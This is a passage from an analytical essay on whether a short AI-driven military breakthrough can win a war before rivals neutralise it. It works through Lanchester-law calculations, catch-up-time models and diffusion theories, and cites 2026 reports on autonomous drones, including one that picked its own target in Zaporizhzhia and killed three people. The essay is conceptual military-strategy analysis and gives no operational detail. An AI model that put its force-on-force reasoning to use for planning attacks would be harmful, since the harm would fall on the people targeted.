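# Can a single technological breakthrough win an AI-enabled war before rivals catch up?

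## The claim, the counterclaim and the terms

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort through surveillance images, suggest targets, plan operations and steer weapons. States that lead in AI hope to gain a military advantage, and states that follow try to copy the leader's systems or find ways to defeat them. Military writers disagree about how much such a lead matters. Some argue that rivals close any technical gap so quickly that a war between automated forces depends on which side can build more machines. Others reply that a breakthrough, meaning a new technical capability that sharply increases what a force can do, could settle a war in the months before the rival catches up.

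The dispute is largely about how long the leader needs to get a breakthrough to its forces and win something with it, and how long the rival needs to neutralise it.

### AI-enabled and fully automated war

Fully automated warfare is a hypothetical war in which machines fight and make the tactical decisions without people at the front. The wars of 2026 are AI-enabled conflicts, in which AI helps plan, find targets, or steer weapons while people still make some decisions.

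A weapon can be autonomous even when the rest of the war is not. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of system: remotely piloted drones, which a person controls throughout; AI-assisted systems, which track or recommend targets but leave the decision to fire to an operator; and autonomous weapons, which select and attack a target without further human action once activated. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US military define autonomous weapons in nearly the same words, but Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what the term means. Such weapons are not new. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) noted that many drones and other weapons already had fully automated engagement modes.

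In Ukraine, both armies routinely use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. An operator chooses the target, and software steers the drone through the final seconds even if jamming cuts the radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. But on 6 July, Russian operators launched a drone towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia without designating a target, and its software chose what to attack. The drone missed, hit an apartment building and killed three people.

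That remains the exception. Most combat systems still leave the decision to fire to a commander or operator, weapons makers told RBC-Ukraine's *Год до войны без людей?* ("A year until war without people?"). In the United States, the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Its planned Autonomous Warfare Command is still a concept with a target date of October 2027, and Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes an effort to add autonomous systems to the existing services rather than replace them. No treaty is about to stop the trend. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that states meeting in Geneva in November 2026 gave themselves two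 years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons but did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding one.

Paul Scharre, who writes on autonomous weapons, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that combat may reach a tipping point where it becomes too fast for people to take part in its decisions. No war has reached that point, so present conflicts can only indirectly test claims about fully automated war.

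### The attrition argument

Attrition is war won by the side better able to bear and replace its losses. The essay *The Inevitability of Attrition in Fully Automated Warfare* argues that automated war must take this form. It appeared unsigned and undated on a blog, and the earliest archived copy is from July 2025.

According to this argument, a side that loses a battle can keep fighting as long as its industry keeps working, because machines do not tire or lose morale and factories can replace the ones destroyed. Engineers can also repair and update machines quickly, so each side can answer the other's improvements. Knowledge spreads too, because research is international, spies steal designs, and engineers take captured equipment apart. On this view, any technical lead is therefore temporary. Once the two sides' technology is roughly level, economic and manufacturing strength decides the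 outcome, because the war continues until one side can no longer build machines as fast as it loses them.

One objection the author considers is that a cyber attack could disable an enemy's machines without the need for factories. The author replies that cyber operations depend on data centres, networks and expensive research, and therefore on a strong economy. This shows that cyber power costs money, but not that a war opened by a successful cyber attack would last long enough for factories to matter. Another objection is that automated defences might stop every attack. The author answers that attackers have always found ways around defences.

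The main objection is that a breakthrough could give one side a temporary advantage and so change the course of a conflict. The author grants this but replies that such advantages are "typically short-lived", because open technology and global science ensure that rivals soon understand a breakthrough even where they cannot reproduce it.

The essay offers little evidence. It cites no studies and gives no figures. Its one specific historical example, stealth aircraft, is a poor illustration of a short-lived lead, because the author says that better radar and air defences eroded the advantage "gradually". The essay is useful as a clear statement of a position, but support for that position has to come from elsewhere.

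Better-known writers hold parts of this view. Hammes (2016), in *Cheap Technology Will Challenge U.S. Tactical Dominance*, argued that advances in robotics, AI and manufacturing were putting military power within reach of ever smaller political groups. Gartzke, in *Blood and robots*, starts from the motives for using force rather than from industry, and expects that replacing people with machines will make conflict more frequent but less definitive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons such as drones, which some mathematical models of combat also support. On the other side, *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) disputes the premise that unmanned systems, rather than masses of people, will govern future wars.

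### What the reply leaves open

The breakthrough objection is about what the leader does with its lead, but the reply addresses how long the lead lasts. A short lead can have a permanent result. If a state's government surrenders, the state does not regain its independence when its engineers work out how the winner's drones found their targets.

The essay's conclusion therefore holds only if the war is still going on when the lead runs out, and the author never argues that it will be. The claims about production concern "the long run" and "prolonged" engagements, so they don't apply to a war that ends early. The title also doesn't match the text. If leads are only *typically* short-lived, then attrition is at most typical, and an unusual breakthrough could still avoid it.

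The counterclaim has a longer history in the study of international politics. Rossiter and Layton (2024), in *Warfare in the Robotics Age*, cite research according to which new military technology can "temporarily, yet decisively" upset a balance of power. They quote Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist theorist, who held that differences in the technology of war had often settled the fate of nations when the weaker side could not compensate in other ways. But they also quote Kenneth Waltz, who thought the permanent forces of politics mattered far more than new technology. Like the claim, the counterclaim is incomplete, because showing that a brief lead could decide a war does not show how often a leader can equip its forces and win in time.

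Here, a decisive advantage is one that produces a war result the other side cannot reverse after it has caught up. This is much narrower than a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the debate over very powerful AI for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others, including nuclear powers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes people who believe in a decisive strategic advantage as expecting the leader to hold or even widen its lead indefinitely. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises policies that assume a temporary speed advantage will become permanent. That criticism counts against plans for lasting dominance but not against the narrower claim, since a side can win one war without staying ahead afterwards.

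### The window test

Four quantities turn the dispute into something that evidence can bear on:

- **Fielding time (F)** is the time from a breakthrough to its use by enough of the leader's forces to matter.
- **Catch-up time (C)** is the time from the same breakthrough until a rival has neutralised it.
- **The window** is C minus F, the period in which the leader can use its advantage.
- **Exploitation time (E)** is the time the leader needs, once the breakthrough is in the field, to gain a result that is hard to reverse.

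The breakthrough is decisive if

E < C − F.

Suppose the leader needs 12 months to equip its forces with a new capability and the rival needs 16 months to neutralise it. That gives the leader a four-month window, which is long enough for a six-week campaign but not for a two-year war. The same breakthrough and the same lead would therefore be decisive in the short war but only a passing advantage in the long one.

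The result is sensitive to delay. If fielding takes the leader 15 months rather than 12, a quarter longer, the window shrinks by three quarters to one month, which is too short for even the six-week campaign. If fielding takes 16 months or more, there is no window, so a slow military can gain nothing from a long technical lead.

The test also shows that the essay's appeal to speed is incomplete, because quick updates help the leader as well as the rival. The US Air Force's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built by Anduril, has switched between two firms' autonomy software in mid-flight, which Hindustan Times takes to mean that new tactics can reach the aircraft as software updates. If such updates cut fielding from 12 months to three and catch-up from 16 months to four, the leader's window shrinks from four months to one. The leader's advantage then depends on whether its campaign has also sped up,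 and it may not have, because troops still have to cross ground and supplies still have to reach them. This is the strongest version of the attrition argument, and it has some present-day support. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports that the war in Ukraine has cut development cycles from years to months.

The test simplifies by treating neutralisation as a single date, when a new weapon usually loses its effect gradually. It also takes E as given, although E depends on the size of the breakthrough and on the leader's aims. Seizing an island may take weeks, while defeating a large state takes years. But if a rival with its industry intact later retakes the island, the seizure was not decisive.

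### When the rival's response begins

Catch-up time, C, is measured from the breakthrough, but a rival cannot respond until it knows about the breakthrough. If the leader keeps the capability secret, the rival may not start work until the leader first uses it. Suppose the rival needs 16 months from the day it learns of the breakthrough. If it learns at once, C is 16 months and the window is four months, as before. If it learns only when the leader attacks in month 12, C is 28 months and the window is 16 months, which is still too short for a two-year war.

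States do not always want to keep their weapons secret, because a weapon cannot deter rivals who do not know about it. China showed several models of drones designed to fly alongside fighter jets at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. According to The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), Pentagon officials concluded that their own programme was behind and pressed American companies to move faster. Anduril began making similar aircraft in March 2026, three months ahead of schedule. The parade sped up an existing American programme before either country had used such aircraft against the other.

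Using a weapon in battle reveals more about it than showing it in a parade. Investigators found a consumer minicomputer, sold from $249, in the wreckage of the Zaporizhzhia attack. It was unencrypted, so specialists could read the terrain images the drone used to navigate and the code that specified its targets. A Ukrainian interviewee in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped", 2026) said his side learns of a new Russian device every two or three weeks, when one comes down intact or fails to explode. A side that tries out a breakthrough in small numbers therefore risks prompting its rival to respond before its own forces are ready to take advantage of the technology.

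### Copying and countering

A rival can neutralise a breakthrough by copying it or by finding a countermeasure. Copying depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology or the knowledge behind it from the first user to others. A countermeasure is a device or tactic that blunts the new weapon without reproducing it. For example, an army can jam the radio link of an enemy drone without knowing how to build the drone. Rossiter and Layton draw the same distinction between emulating an advantage and offsetting it.

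Rivals can catch up by copying the technology or countering it, and the faster route sets the catch-up time, C. If copying takes 30 months and a countermeasure takes 13, then C is 13, and a leader that needed 12 months to equip its forces has one month left. Evidence that rivals copy slowly therefore gives only an upper limit on how long the advantage lasts. The leader may defeat the countermeasure, as both armies in Ukraine have tried to do with drones that need no radio link, but fielding that improvement also takes time.

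A rival that understands what has happened has not yet completed either route, and the essay's reply is too hasty on this point. It can take years to repair a weakness after discovering it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the American Columbia-class nuclear missile submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. A rival might fix a software weakness with an update, but if the weakness lay in a submarine's design, the rival could understand the threat within weeks and remain vulnerable for a decade.

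## What a mathematical model of combat says about a short lead

Whether a short lead can settle a war depends partly on how much damage the leader can do before the lead ends. Analysts often estimate this with equations from 1915 and 1916, which the English engineer Frederick Lanchester and M. Osipov, writing in Russia, worked out independently. A century later, many of the US Army's combat simulations were still based on modified versions of these equations.

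### The square law

Lanchester's square law describes two forces whose units can all see and shoot at each other. Each side's losses per day equal the number of enemy units still fighting, multiplied by the enemy's kill rate, which is the number of opponents one unit destroys in a day. If the leader has L machines with kill rate l, and the rival has R machines with kill rate r, then

leader's losses per day = r × R

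rival's losses per day = l × L.

These two equations imply that l × L² − r × R² stays constant throughout the fight. A force's strength is therefore its kill rate times the square of its numbers, and the stronger side wins if both fight to the end. Doubling a force's kill rate doubles its strength, but doubling its numbers quadruples its strength, because a larger force fires more shots and takes more shots to destroy. So a force with four times the enemy's kill rate is only a match for an enemy twice its size.

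Losses also compound. A machine destroyed today cannot fire tomorrow, so the side that falls behind does less damage each day and falls further behind. A temporary advantage can therefore have effects after it ends.

### A lead of five days

The figures in this example don't describe any real weapon. Two forces each have 1,000 machines and a kill rate of 0.02 a day, so each side loses 20 machines on the first day. If nothing changes, they wear each other down at the same pace and neither wins. Now suppose a breakthrough quadruples one side's kill rate to 0.08 across its whole force.

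If the lead lasts, the leader destroys the rival's entire force in about 13.7 days and has 866 machines left. If the rival instead neutralises the breakthrough after five days, the two sides' machines are equally good from then on, but the leader has 919 left and the rival has 617. That numerical advantage is enough for the leader to win if both sides fight on. The rival loses its last machine about 41 days later, when the leader still has about 681.

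The attrition essay argues that because technical leads are short, production must decide the war. In this example the lead is short and the rival catches up completely, but it still loses. However, the example leaves out factories, which the essay's argument depends on.

### Adding factories

After five days, the leader has 919 machines and the rival has 617 of equal quality. The leader is losing 12.3 machines a day and the rival 18.4. If each side builds exactly as many as it loses, the front holds steady. The rival therefore needs about 49% more output than the leader just to keep its position.

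If both sides build 15 machines a day, the rival's force lasts about 80 days instead of 41, but it still loses because the gap between the two forces keeps growing.

With enough extra production, however, the rival can reverse the trend. If the leader builds its 12.3 machines a day and the rival builds 25, the rival draws level after about 32 days, when each side has about 847 machines. The leader has none left after about 100 days. The attrition argument holds in this case, because the five-day lead only delays a result that the rival's higher output determines.

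For that to happen, the rival must outproduce the leader by more than about 49% and its factories must keep running. A smaller surplus takes longer to have an effect. At 20 machines a day, the rival would need about 160 days to destroy the leader's force. Even at 18.4 machines a day, it would be replacing its entire original force every 54 days. Makers of small drones might manage that, but a navy whose submarines take a decade to build could not. The equations leave out the possibility that the leader uses its five days to bomb the rival's factories or capture the ground they stand on.

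Greater output has sometimes overcome better quality. According to an essay from the Hoover Institution, a US research institute, the Soviet Union built 24,000 T-34 tanks in 1943 while Germany built 1,800 Panthers, and this difference in production was decisive at the battle of Kursk, where Soviet losses were several times Germany's. Under the square law, a Panther would have needed about 178 times a T-34's kill rate to make up for those numbers. Counting Germany's other tanks would lower that figure, but no plausible correction would reduce it to a level that better engineering could achieve.

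Some American military writers fear that the United States would have to fight such a war as the weaker industrial power. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026) warns that the country faces "shrinking windows of superiority" if its adversaries field autonomous systems, improve countermeasures and mass-produce equipment faster than it does. In that account, the American advantage erodes during extended operations.

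### When only part of the force has the new weapon

The calculation so far assumes that the leader equips every machine on the first day, which no armed force does. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, counts eight bottlenecks that keep the Pentagon from adopting AI as quickly as it wants. If only 5% of the leader's machines have the fourfold kill rate, the average kill rate across its force rises from 0.02 to 0.023. After five days of fighting, the leader has 906 machines and the rival has 891, assuming losses fall evenly on the leader's old and new machines.

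The same breakthrough, again lasting five days, is now almost worthless. In the model, the leader still wins at equal quality, with about 164 machines left after another 120 days. But the rival needs only 1.7% more output than the leader to hold its position, which a slightly better repair service could supply.

| Fourfold lead | Leader's machines afterwards | Rival's machines afterwards | Output the rival needs to hold, relative to the leader's |
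|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day, whole force equipped | 981 | 921 | 1.07 times |
| 5 days, whole force equipped | 919 | 617 | 1.49 times |
| 10 days, whole force equipped | 876 | 260 | 3.37 times |
| 5 days, 5% of force equipped | 906 | 891 | 1.02 times |

The leading side could get more from its 50 improved machines by sending them all to one place. Against 50 ordinary machines cut off from help, the improved machines would win in the same 13.7 days and have 43 left. Such a win might matter a great deal at a headquarters or a major port.

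The table supports each side of the dispute under different conditions. If the lead lasts only one day, or the new technology reaches only a twentieth of the leader's force, production still determines the outcome. If the lead lasts ten days and the leader's whole force is equipped, the rival has a quarter of its force left and would need more than three times the leader's output to hold out.

### Quantity against quality

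A rival that starts with enough machines may not need to catch up technically. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a January report from the US research institute RAND, considers how AI could change four contests in war: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. It examines the rival's possible advantage in numbers under the first contest, using the square law.

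ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* recounts an example in which 300 autonomous fighters meet 950 cheaper drones, and each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win, and about 304 of them survive.

ScienceBlog describes the fighters as killing nine drones for every loss, but under the square law that rate holds only when the two sides have equal numbers. It falls quickly when the fighters are outnumbered, so over this whole battle they would destroy about 646 drones, or just over two for each fighter lost.

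The nine-to-one figure comes from 1945. The RAND researchers estimate that Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, and that three times as many Mustangs would have offset that advantage. They suggest that a side probably can't achieve a much larger quality advantage over a sophisticated opponent of similar standing.

Cost used to limit the strategy of outnumbering a better opponent, because three times as many aircraft usually cost more than the force they offset. The RAND researchers estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, a robotic force three times as large would cost about 64% as much as the J-20s it offset. Autonomous aircraft also need no pilots or life support, and an air force could store them for years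 and test them occasionally, as it does with missiles.

Those savings are less certain than the arithmetic. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, presents autonomous aircraft as a potentially cheaper alternative to crewed fighters but warns about their cost. It also compares only the price of each aircraft, leaving out development, testing and upkeep. For the F-35 fighter programme, the US Government Accountability Office put lifetime upkeep at $1.58 trillion. The goal of "affordable mass" is also vague. The term entered American defence debate in 2021 as an idea about munitions, and Benitez (2026), in *From Slogan to Standard*, still wants the Pentagon to define it.

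The weakest part of the RAND case, as applied to the breakthrough argument, is its ceiling on the quality advantage. One aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence of the largest advantage that future software could bring. At a cost ratio of 4.7, outnumbering the leader with cheaper forces costs less than matching its spending until the quality gap reaches about 22 to one, and more beyond that. A breakthrough that large would be extraordinary, but people who believe in decisive breakthroughs are already assuming an extraordinary one.

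Below that level, a rival with a larger force can make up for much of its technological disadvantage. A force of 1,500 facing 1,000 needs only 44% of its opponent's kill rate to be equally strong. The Strategist's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* makes the same point about air combat, where the larger side only needs to get close enough in quality for its numbers to make up the difference. But the extra machines must already exist and be within reach of the fighting. A rival that has to build them after the attack must again compete on production, starting from behind.

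### Hiding, command and cyber attack

The RAND researchers doubt that AI would let the leading side find everything its rival owns and destroy it in one campaign. They expect AI to speed up the search by combining data from many sensors, but also to help the side that is hiding. They describe "fog of war machines", systems that would coordinate decoys, produce fake radio traffic and time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage. If the hiding side can hide its tanks among thousands of plausible false targets, it doesn't have to make them invisible.

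Part of the researchers' case is that combining sensor data into one correct picture is an NP-hard problem, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in a practical time. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because an approximate picture may be good enough to aim a missile, and many NP-hard problems have good approximate solutions. Their stronger argument is that no amount of computing power lets a machine analyse information it doesn't have.

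The researchers similarly expect armies to keep mission command, in which senior leaders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. They don't expect AI to shift all decisions to one central commander or to swarms. Forward units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, so faster thinking at either level doesn't remove the need for the other. This rules out one route to a sudden victory, because even with a superb AI planner, the side with the lead in AI would still depend on its units and their communications.

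According to the RAND findings, cyber attackers now have a structural advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders must protect all their software. In the long run, AI could reduce that advantage by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws, though attackers would still get into some networks and could target the defensive AI itself.

Before those defences are in place, being first could matter a great deal. In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, the former US navy secretary and current RAND board member called the first mover's advantage in AI-enabled cyber operations "significant but perishable". A state that moves first can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them, or plant hidden access in an opponent's.

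Under the square law, a short-lived advantage of this kind could still be valuable. Suppose a cyber attack permanently disables 300 of the rival's 1,000 machines on the first morning, and the rival repairs the flaw by evening. If the two sides' machines are equally good, the leader's 1,000 then defeat the remaining 700, and about 714 survive. If the rival can instead restart the 300 machines the next day, the advantage largely disappears, unless the leader has destroyed them by then.

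The report recommends that Washington not rely on "an unassailable AI first-mover advantage" and spend instead on approaches that will last, according to Homeland Security News Wire, which reprinted the findings. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), which RAND also lists among its publications, presents the short period before rivals acquire a discovery as an opportunity to turn it into lasting strength. These positions are compatible, since a government can doubt that its lead will last and still prepare to use it quickly.

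### Assumptions behind the square law

Lanchester's square law assumes aimed fire, in which every unit can find a target and switch to another as soon as it destroys the first. His linear law covers fire into an area, such as shelling a wood where the gunners can't see anyone. The number of hits then depends on how many targets are in the wood as well as how many guns are firing. Each side's losses are proportional to the product of the two forces' sizes, so the ratio between their losses stays the same whatever those sizes are.

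An early lead does not compound under these conditions. Suppose again that each side would lose 20 machines on the first day at equal quality, but one side has a fourfold lead for five days. The leader ends that period with about 920 machines against 682. The two sides then lose machines one for one, so the gap stays at about 240, whereas under the square law it grew from 302 to 681. The rival also needs only to match the leader's output to hold its position, while under the square law it needed 49% more. This makes the attrition argument much stronger.

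The outcome of the RAND air battle also reverses under the linear law, which measures strength as the kill rate times the number of units. The 300 fighters then have a strength of 2,700 against the drones' 950 and win easily. RAND's findings on quantity and on hiding are therefore in tension. If deception works well enough that forces must search for targets and often miss, having more units becomes less of an advantage.

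Terrain also matters, because a mountain pass may let only 100 machines on each side fight at once, and the rest of a large force adds nothing until it can join the fight. A commander can also attack a divided force one group at a time. If the leader catches the rival's 1,000 machines in two groups of 500, its own 1,000 defeat the first group with 866 left and the second with 707 left, without any advantage in kill rate. A breakthrough in reconnaissance or movement could therefore win a battle even if the leader's weapons were no deadlier than before.

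Real kill rates also change as people adapt. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Beast in the Machine*, the historian Trevor Dupuy observed that armies spread out as weapons grew more lethal. By the Second World War they also relied more on camouflage and mobility. Dispersal requires no new technology. If the rival in the worked example scattered its machines after two days, and this returned the leader's kill rate to normal without weakening the rival's own fire, the leader would have 963 machines and the rival 843. The rival would then need about 14% more output to hold.

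Missile warfare favours the leader more than the law implies, because the damage comes in bursts. Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a model of this kind of fighting in 1995. In an illustrative case, two fleets have ten ships each, and every ship fires four accurate missiles in a salvo and shoots down four, so nothing gets through on either side. If new guidance software lets each of the leader's ships fire five accurate missiles, a 25% advantage, 50 arrive and ten get through. If one hit disables a ship and the ten hits fall on different ships, the rival loses its whole fleet in one exchange and the leader loses nothing, even if the advantage lasts only an afternoon.

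Under the square law, both sides also fight to the last machine. Human units usually stop well before that, at what military analysts call a breakpoint. Dorothy Kneeland Clark first defined the idea in a 1954 study of infantry battalions, though the Dupuy Institute, which studies past combat, notes that she found it less clear-cut than it seemed. If the rival in the worked example gave up after losing 30% of its force, it would do so on the fourth day, before the five-day lead ran out. Machines have no morale, so an automated force might fight longer. But a government would decide when to surrender, and it could do so with most of its machines intact if the enemy had reached the capital.

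Retreat, by contrast, can reduce the value of a short lead. A rival that withdraws its 1,000 machines behind a river on the first day loses ground but keeps the force that the leader needed to destroy. If it can stay out of range until its engineers have a countermeasure, it returns to the fight with equally effective machines and nearly equal numbers. A five-day lead then gains the leader only the ground it took in that time, and only if it can hold that ground.

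## Theories of how fast military technology spreads

The examples above used assumed leads of one, five or ten days. The traditional view in international relations is that real leads are short because rivals catch up easily. A follower can avoid the leader's research costs and dead ends, and spend the savings on improving the design. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called this the advantage of backwardness. Waltz likewise expected the major powers' weapons to become much alike. The attrition essay relies on a similar idea.

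In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that rivals can take decades to match the most complex weapons. They point out that if copying were easy, states would have little reason to invent weapons at all. A US Army researcher, however, wrote in 2026 that rivals reproduce advances in AI within months or even weeks. The estimates are so far apart partly because the first is for complex weapons and the second is for advances in AI.

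### Learning, building and using

To copy a breakthrough, a rival must learn how it works, build it in useful numbers and train its forces to use it well. The leader also has to build and train, but it already knows how its own breakthrough works. Let k be the time the rival needs to learn, b the time a side needs to build the new capability, and u the time it then needs to use it well. If each step starts when the previous one ends, then

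F = b(leader) + u(leader)

C = k + b(rival) + u(rival)

window = k + [b(rival) − b(leader)] + [u(rival) − u(leader)].

Suppose each side needs six months to build a new technology and 12 to train with it, and the rival learns how it works two months after the leader does. The leader is then ready two months before the rival. When both sides take equally long to build and train, the leader's window equals the time it kept the breakthrough secret.

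If the rival needs five years to build the weapon instead of six months, the window grows to 56 months. But if the leader's officers resist the change and its training takes 15 months instead of 12, a rival that builds as fast as the leader is ready a month before the leader is. These figures cover only copying, and a countermeasure could close the window sooner.

### How ideas spread

Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the US Army Cyber Institute, argued in a March 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the time rivals take to catch up is now very short for AI. He calls this "idea fluidity". Researchers publish their methods, companies release trained models, and specialists move between countries, so nobody can keep an important algorithm to themselves for long.

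He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which only nine states have today, even though the physics of fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century. Those states needed enriched uranium and precision machinery, which are scarce and which other governments can deny them. AI also requires physical resources, mainly computing power, but companies sell the chips around the world and American export controls have proved porous. Knowledge about AI also spreads in more detail, because companies publish technical reports and training methods as well as general principles.

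Dotterrer gives two main examples. In March 2023 someone leaked LLaMA, a language model made by the US company Meta, and within weeks outside programmers had produced versions that followed instructions, handled images or ran on weaker computers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which combined techniques from Western research and rivalled the best American models despite severe limits on computing power. He estimates that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are about three months behind the leading models.

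This evidence comes mostly from ideas their inventors chose to publish. The LLaMA leak differs because it gave outsiders a finished model, so they had nothing to rediscover. A defence laboratory that found a much better way to spot hidden missile launchers would publish neither the method nor the model. Its rival would have to steal the method, work it out independently or recover it from captured equipment, so k could be much longer than a few weeks. Most of the research behind a secret military algorithm would probably still be public, so the rival would not start from nothing.

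If ideas spread this quickly, how long a lead lasts depends on who builds and adapts faster. Dotterrer therefore expects the advantage to pass to countries with the computing power, talent and organisational speed to use ideas that everyone has. The United States has more than 4,000 data centres and China has about 400, and large American cloud companies spend about five times as much as their Chinese counterparts. But China has more than twice the electricity generating capacity of the United States and is adding capacity 15 times as fast. Armed forces also need computers that work on ships, in aircraft and at forward bases, where the enemy may cut the link to a data centre.

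The argument's two claims are in some tension, because the easier it is to buy chips, the less time a lead in computing power should last. Both can hold only if individual chips are easy to obtain but very large amounts of computing power, and the electricity it needs, remain scarce.

### Why a blueprint is not enough

Gilli and Gilli focus mainly on how long a rival needs to build a copy of a new weapon. They argue that copying gives a country an advantage only if it can enter the industry cheaply and acquire the inventor's know-how quickly. Industrial powers could do both around 1900, but weapons have since become more complex, which has made both harder.

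A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. If any part could interfere with any other, a thousand times as many parts would mean about a million times as many possible conflicts. Most parts never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has grown too. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 had 5.6 million in 2015.

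Much of what engineers learn by solving these problems is tacit knowledge, which they cannot fully write down. It is also spread across an organisation. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a single defector could pass on only a fraction of what the group knew.

Even the original maker of a technology can lose the knowledge needed to make it. The United States failed repeatedly to reproduce Fogbank, a material it had made for nuclear warheads in the 1980s, because it had kept few records and most of the experienced staff had left. It needed ten years and more than $90 million to succeed. In another case, the Soviet Union learned from spies how to make quiet American submarine propellers, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

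Gilli and Gilli test their argument on two attempts to copy military technology. In 1906 Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought, which had the firepower of two or three older battleships. Germany was badly placed to respond because it had only about a decade of experience building modern warships, and its navy had halted research on turbines and long-range guns. Yet it matched the British design within three to five years. At the battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shots and 2.3% of German shots hit their targets.

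China had far more help when it tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth fighters, and it obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. It also spent some $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after the F-22, with older and weaker engines than its designers intended. Each country spent about 20 years on its aircraft, so China saved little time by copying.

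These two cases show that access to designs is not enough, but they are a narrow basis for a general theory. The political scientist Michael Horowitz had already described stealth as an outlier that was uniquely hard to copy. The evidence on the J-20 also ends around the start of 2019, when the aircraft was new. Copying also appears to save more than Gilli and Gilli report. They put the saving at 14–20%, but the prices they cite, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, make the J-20 about 16–30% cheaper.

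A larger problem for the breakthrough argument is that the rival may not need to copy the new weapon. Gilli and Gilli accept that countermeasures can be very effective but consider them second best, because a state that can shoot down enemy fighters still has no fighters of its own. That matters to a country that wants to become a great power, but countering the weapon may be enough for one trying to survive the next six months.

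Their argument also applies less to simple weapons. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) accepts it for the most advanced systems but objects that much of the technology that spreads between armed forces, such as cruise missiles, is considerably easier to master. The two authors' own standard of reliability suggests why. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they write that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter such as the F-35. An army that launches hundreds of cheap attack drones can lose one in 20 to engine failure with little effect on the attack.

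### From owning a technology to using it

Countries that have the same technology often get very different results from it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) applies what Horowitz calls adoption-capacity theory to AI. According to this theory, how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. Expensive technologies spread slowly, especially if they have no commercial use. So do innovations that change what a military regards as its main task or threaten the status of its leading group, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

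Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy was the best in the world at using battleships and at first wanted carriers mainly to launch planes that would spot targets for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and learned to use carriers better, as mobile airfields. In the equation above, u(leader) was larger than u(rival). The Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed.

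Commercial demand speeds the spread of military technology. Railways gave 19th-century armies a new way to move troops, but businesses also wanted them for freight, so many countries built dense networks and no state could keep a lasting advantage in railways themselves. Prussia still gained a temporary edge because it was the first to work out how to combine railways, rifles and the telegraph.

Horowitz outlines two possible futures for AI. In one, the most useful military algorithms are close to commercial ones, so they should spread quickly, and being first will bring little lasting benefit. He expects countries to compete on quantity again in that case, because their systems will be of about the same quality. The argument in the attrition essay is similar but omits the condition that military algorithms be close to commercial ones.

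In the other future, the important systems have no civilian counterpart. His main example is a battle-management algorithm that coordinates a whole operation at machine speed. Even image recognition, which has many civilian uses, needs extra protection in war because the enemy will try to hack or deceive it. Such systems would be harder for rivals to copy, so the first user could gain a substantial advantage.

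Computing requirements could either slow or speed the spread of military AI. Training an advanced algorithm may require more computing power than most countries can afford, but running it takes much less, so a country that could not train the system might still be able to use a stolen copy.

Horowitz does not choose between the two futures, and each could come true for a different part of the same force. Dotterrer expects many American military applications to run on commercial models in commercial data centres, which fits the future in which the technology spreads quickly. But he also says that adapting those models to a military problem takes tacit knowledge specific to each organisation. On that point he agrees with Gilli and Gilli, although his estimate of how fast ideas spread seems to contradict theirs.

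### Technologies with many uses

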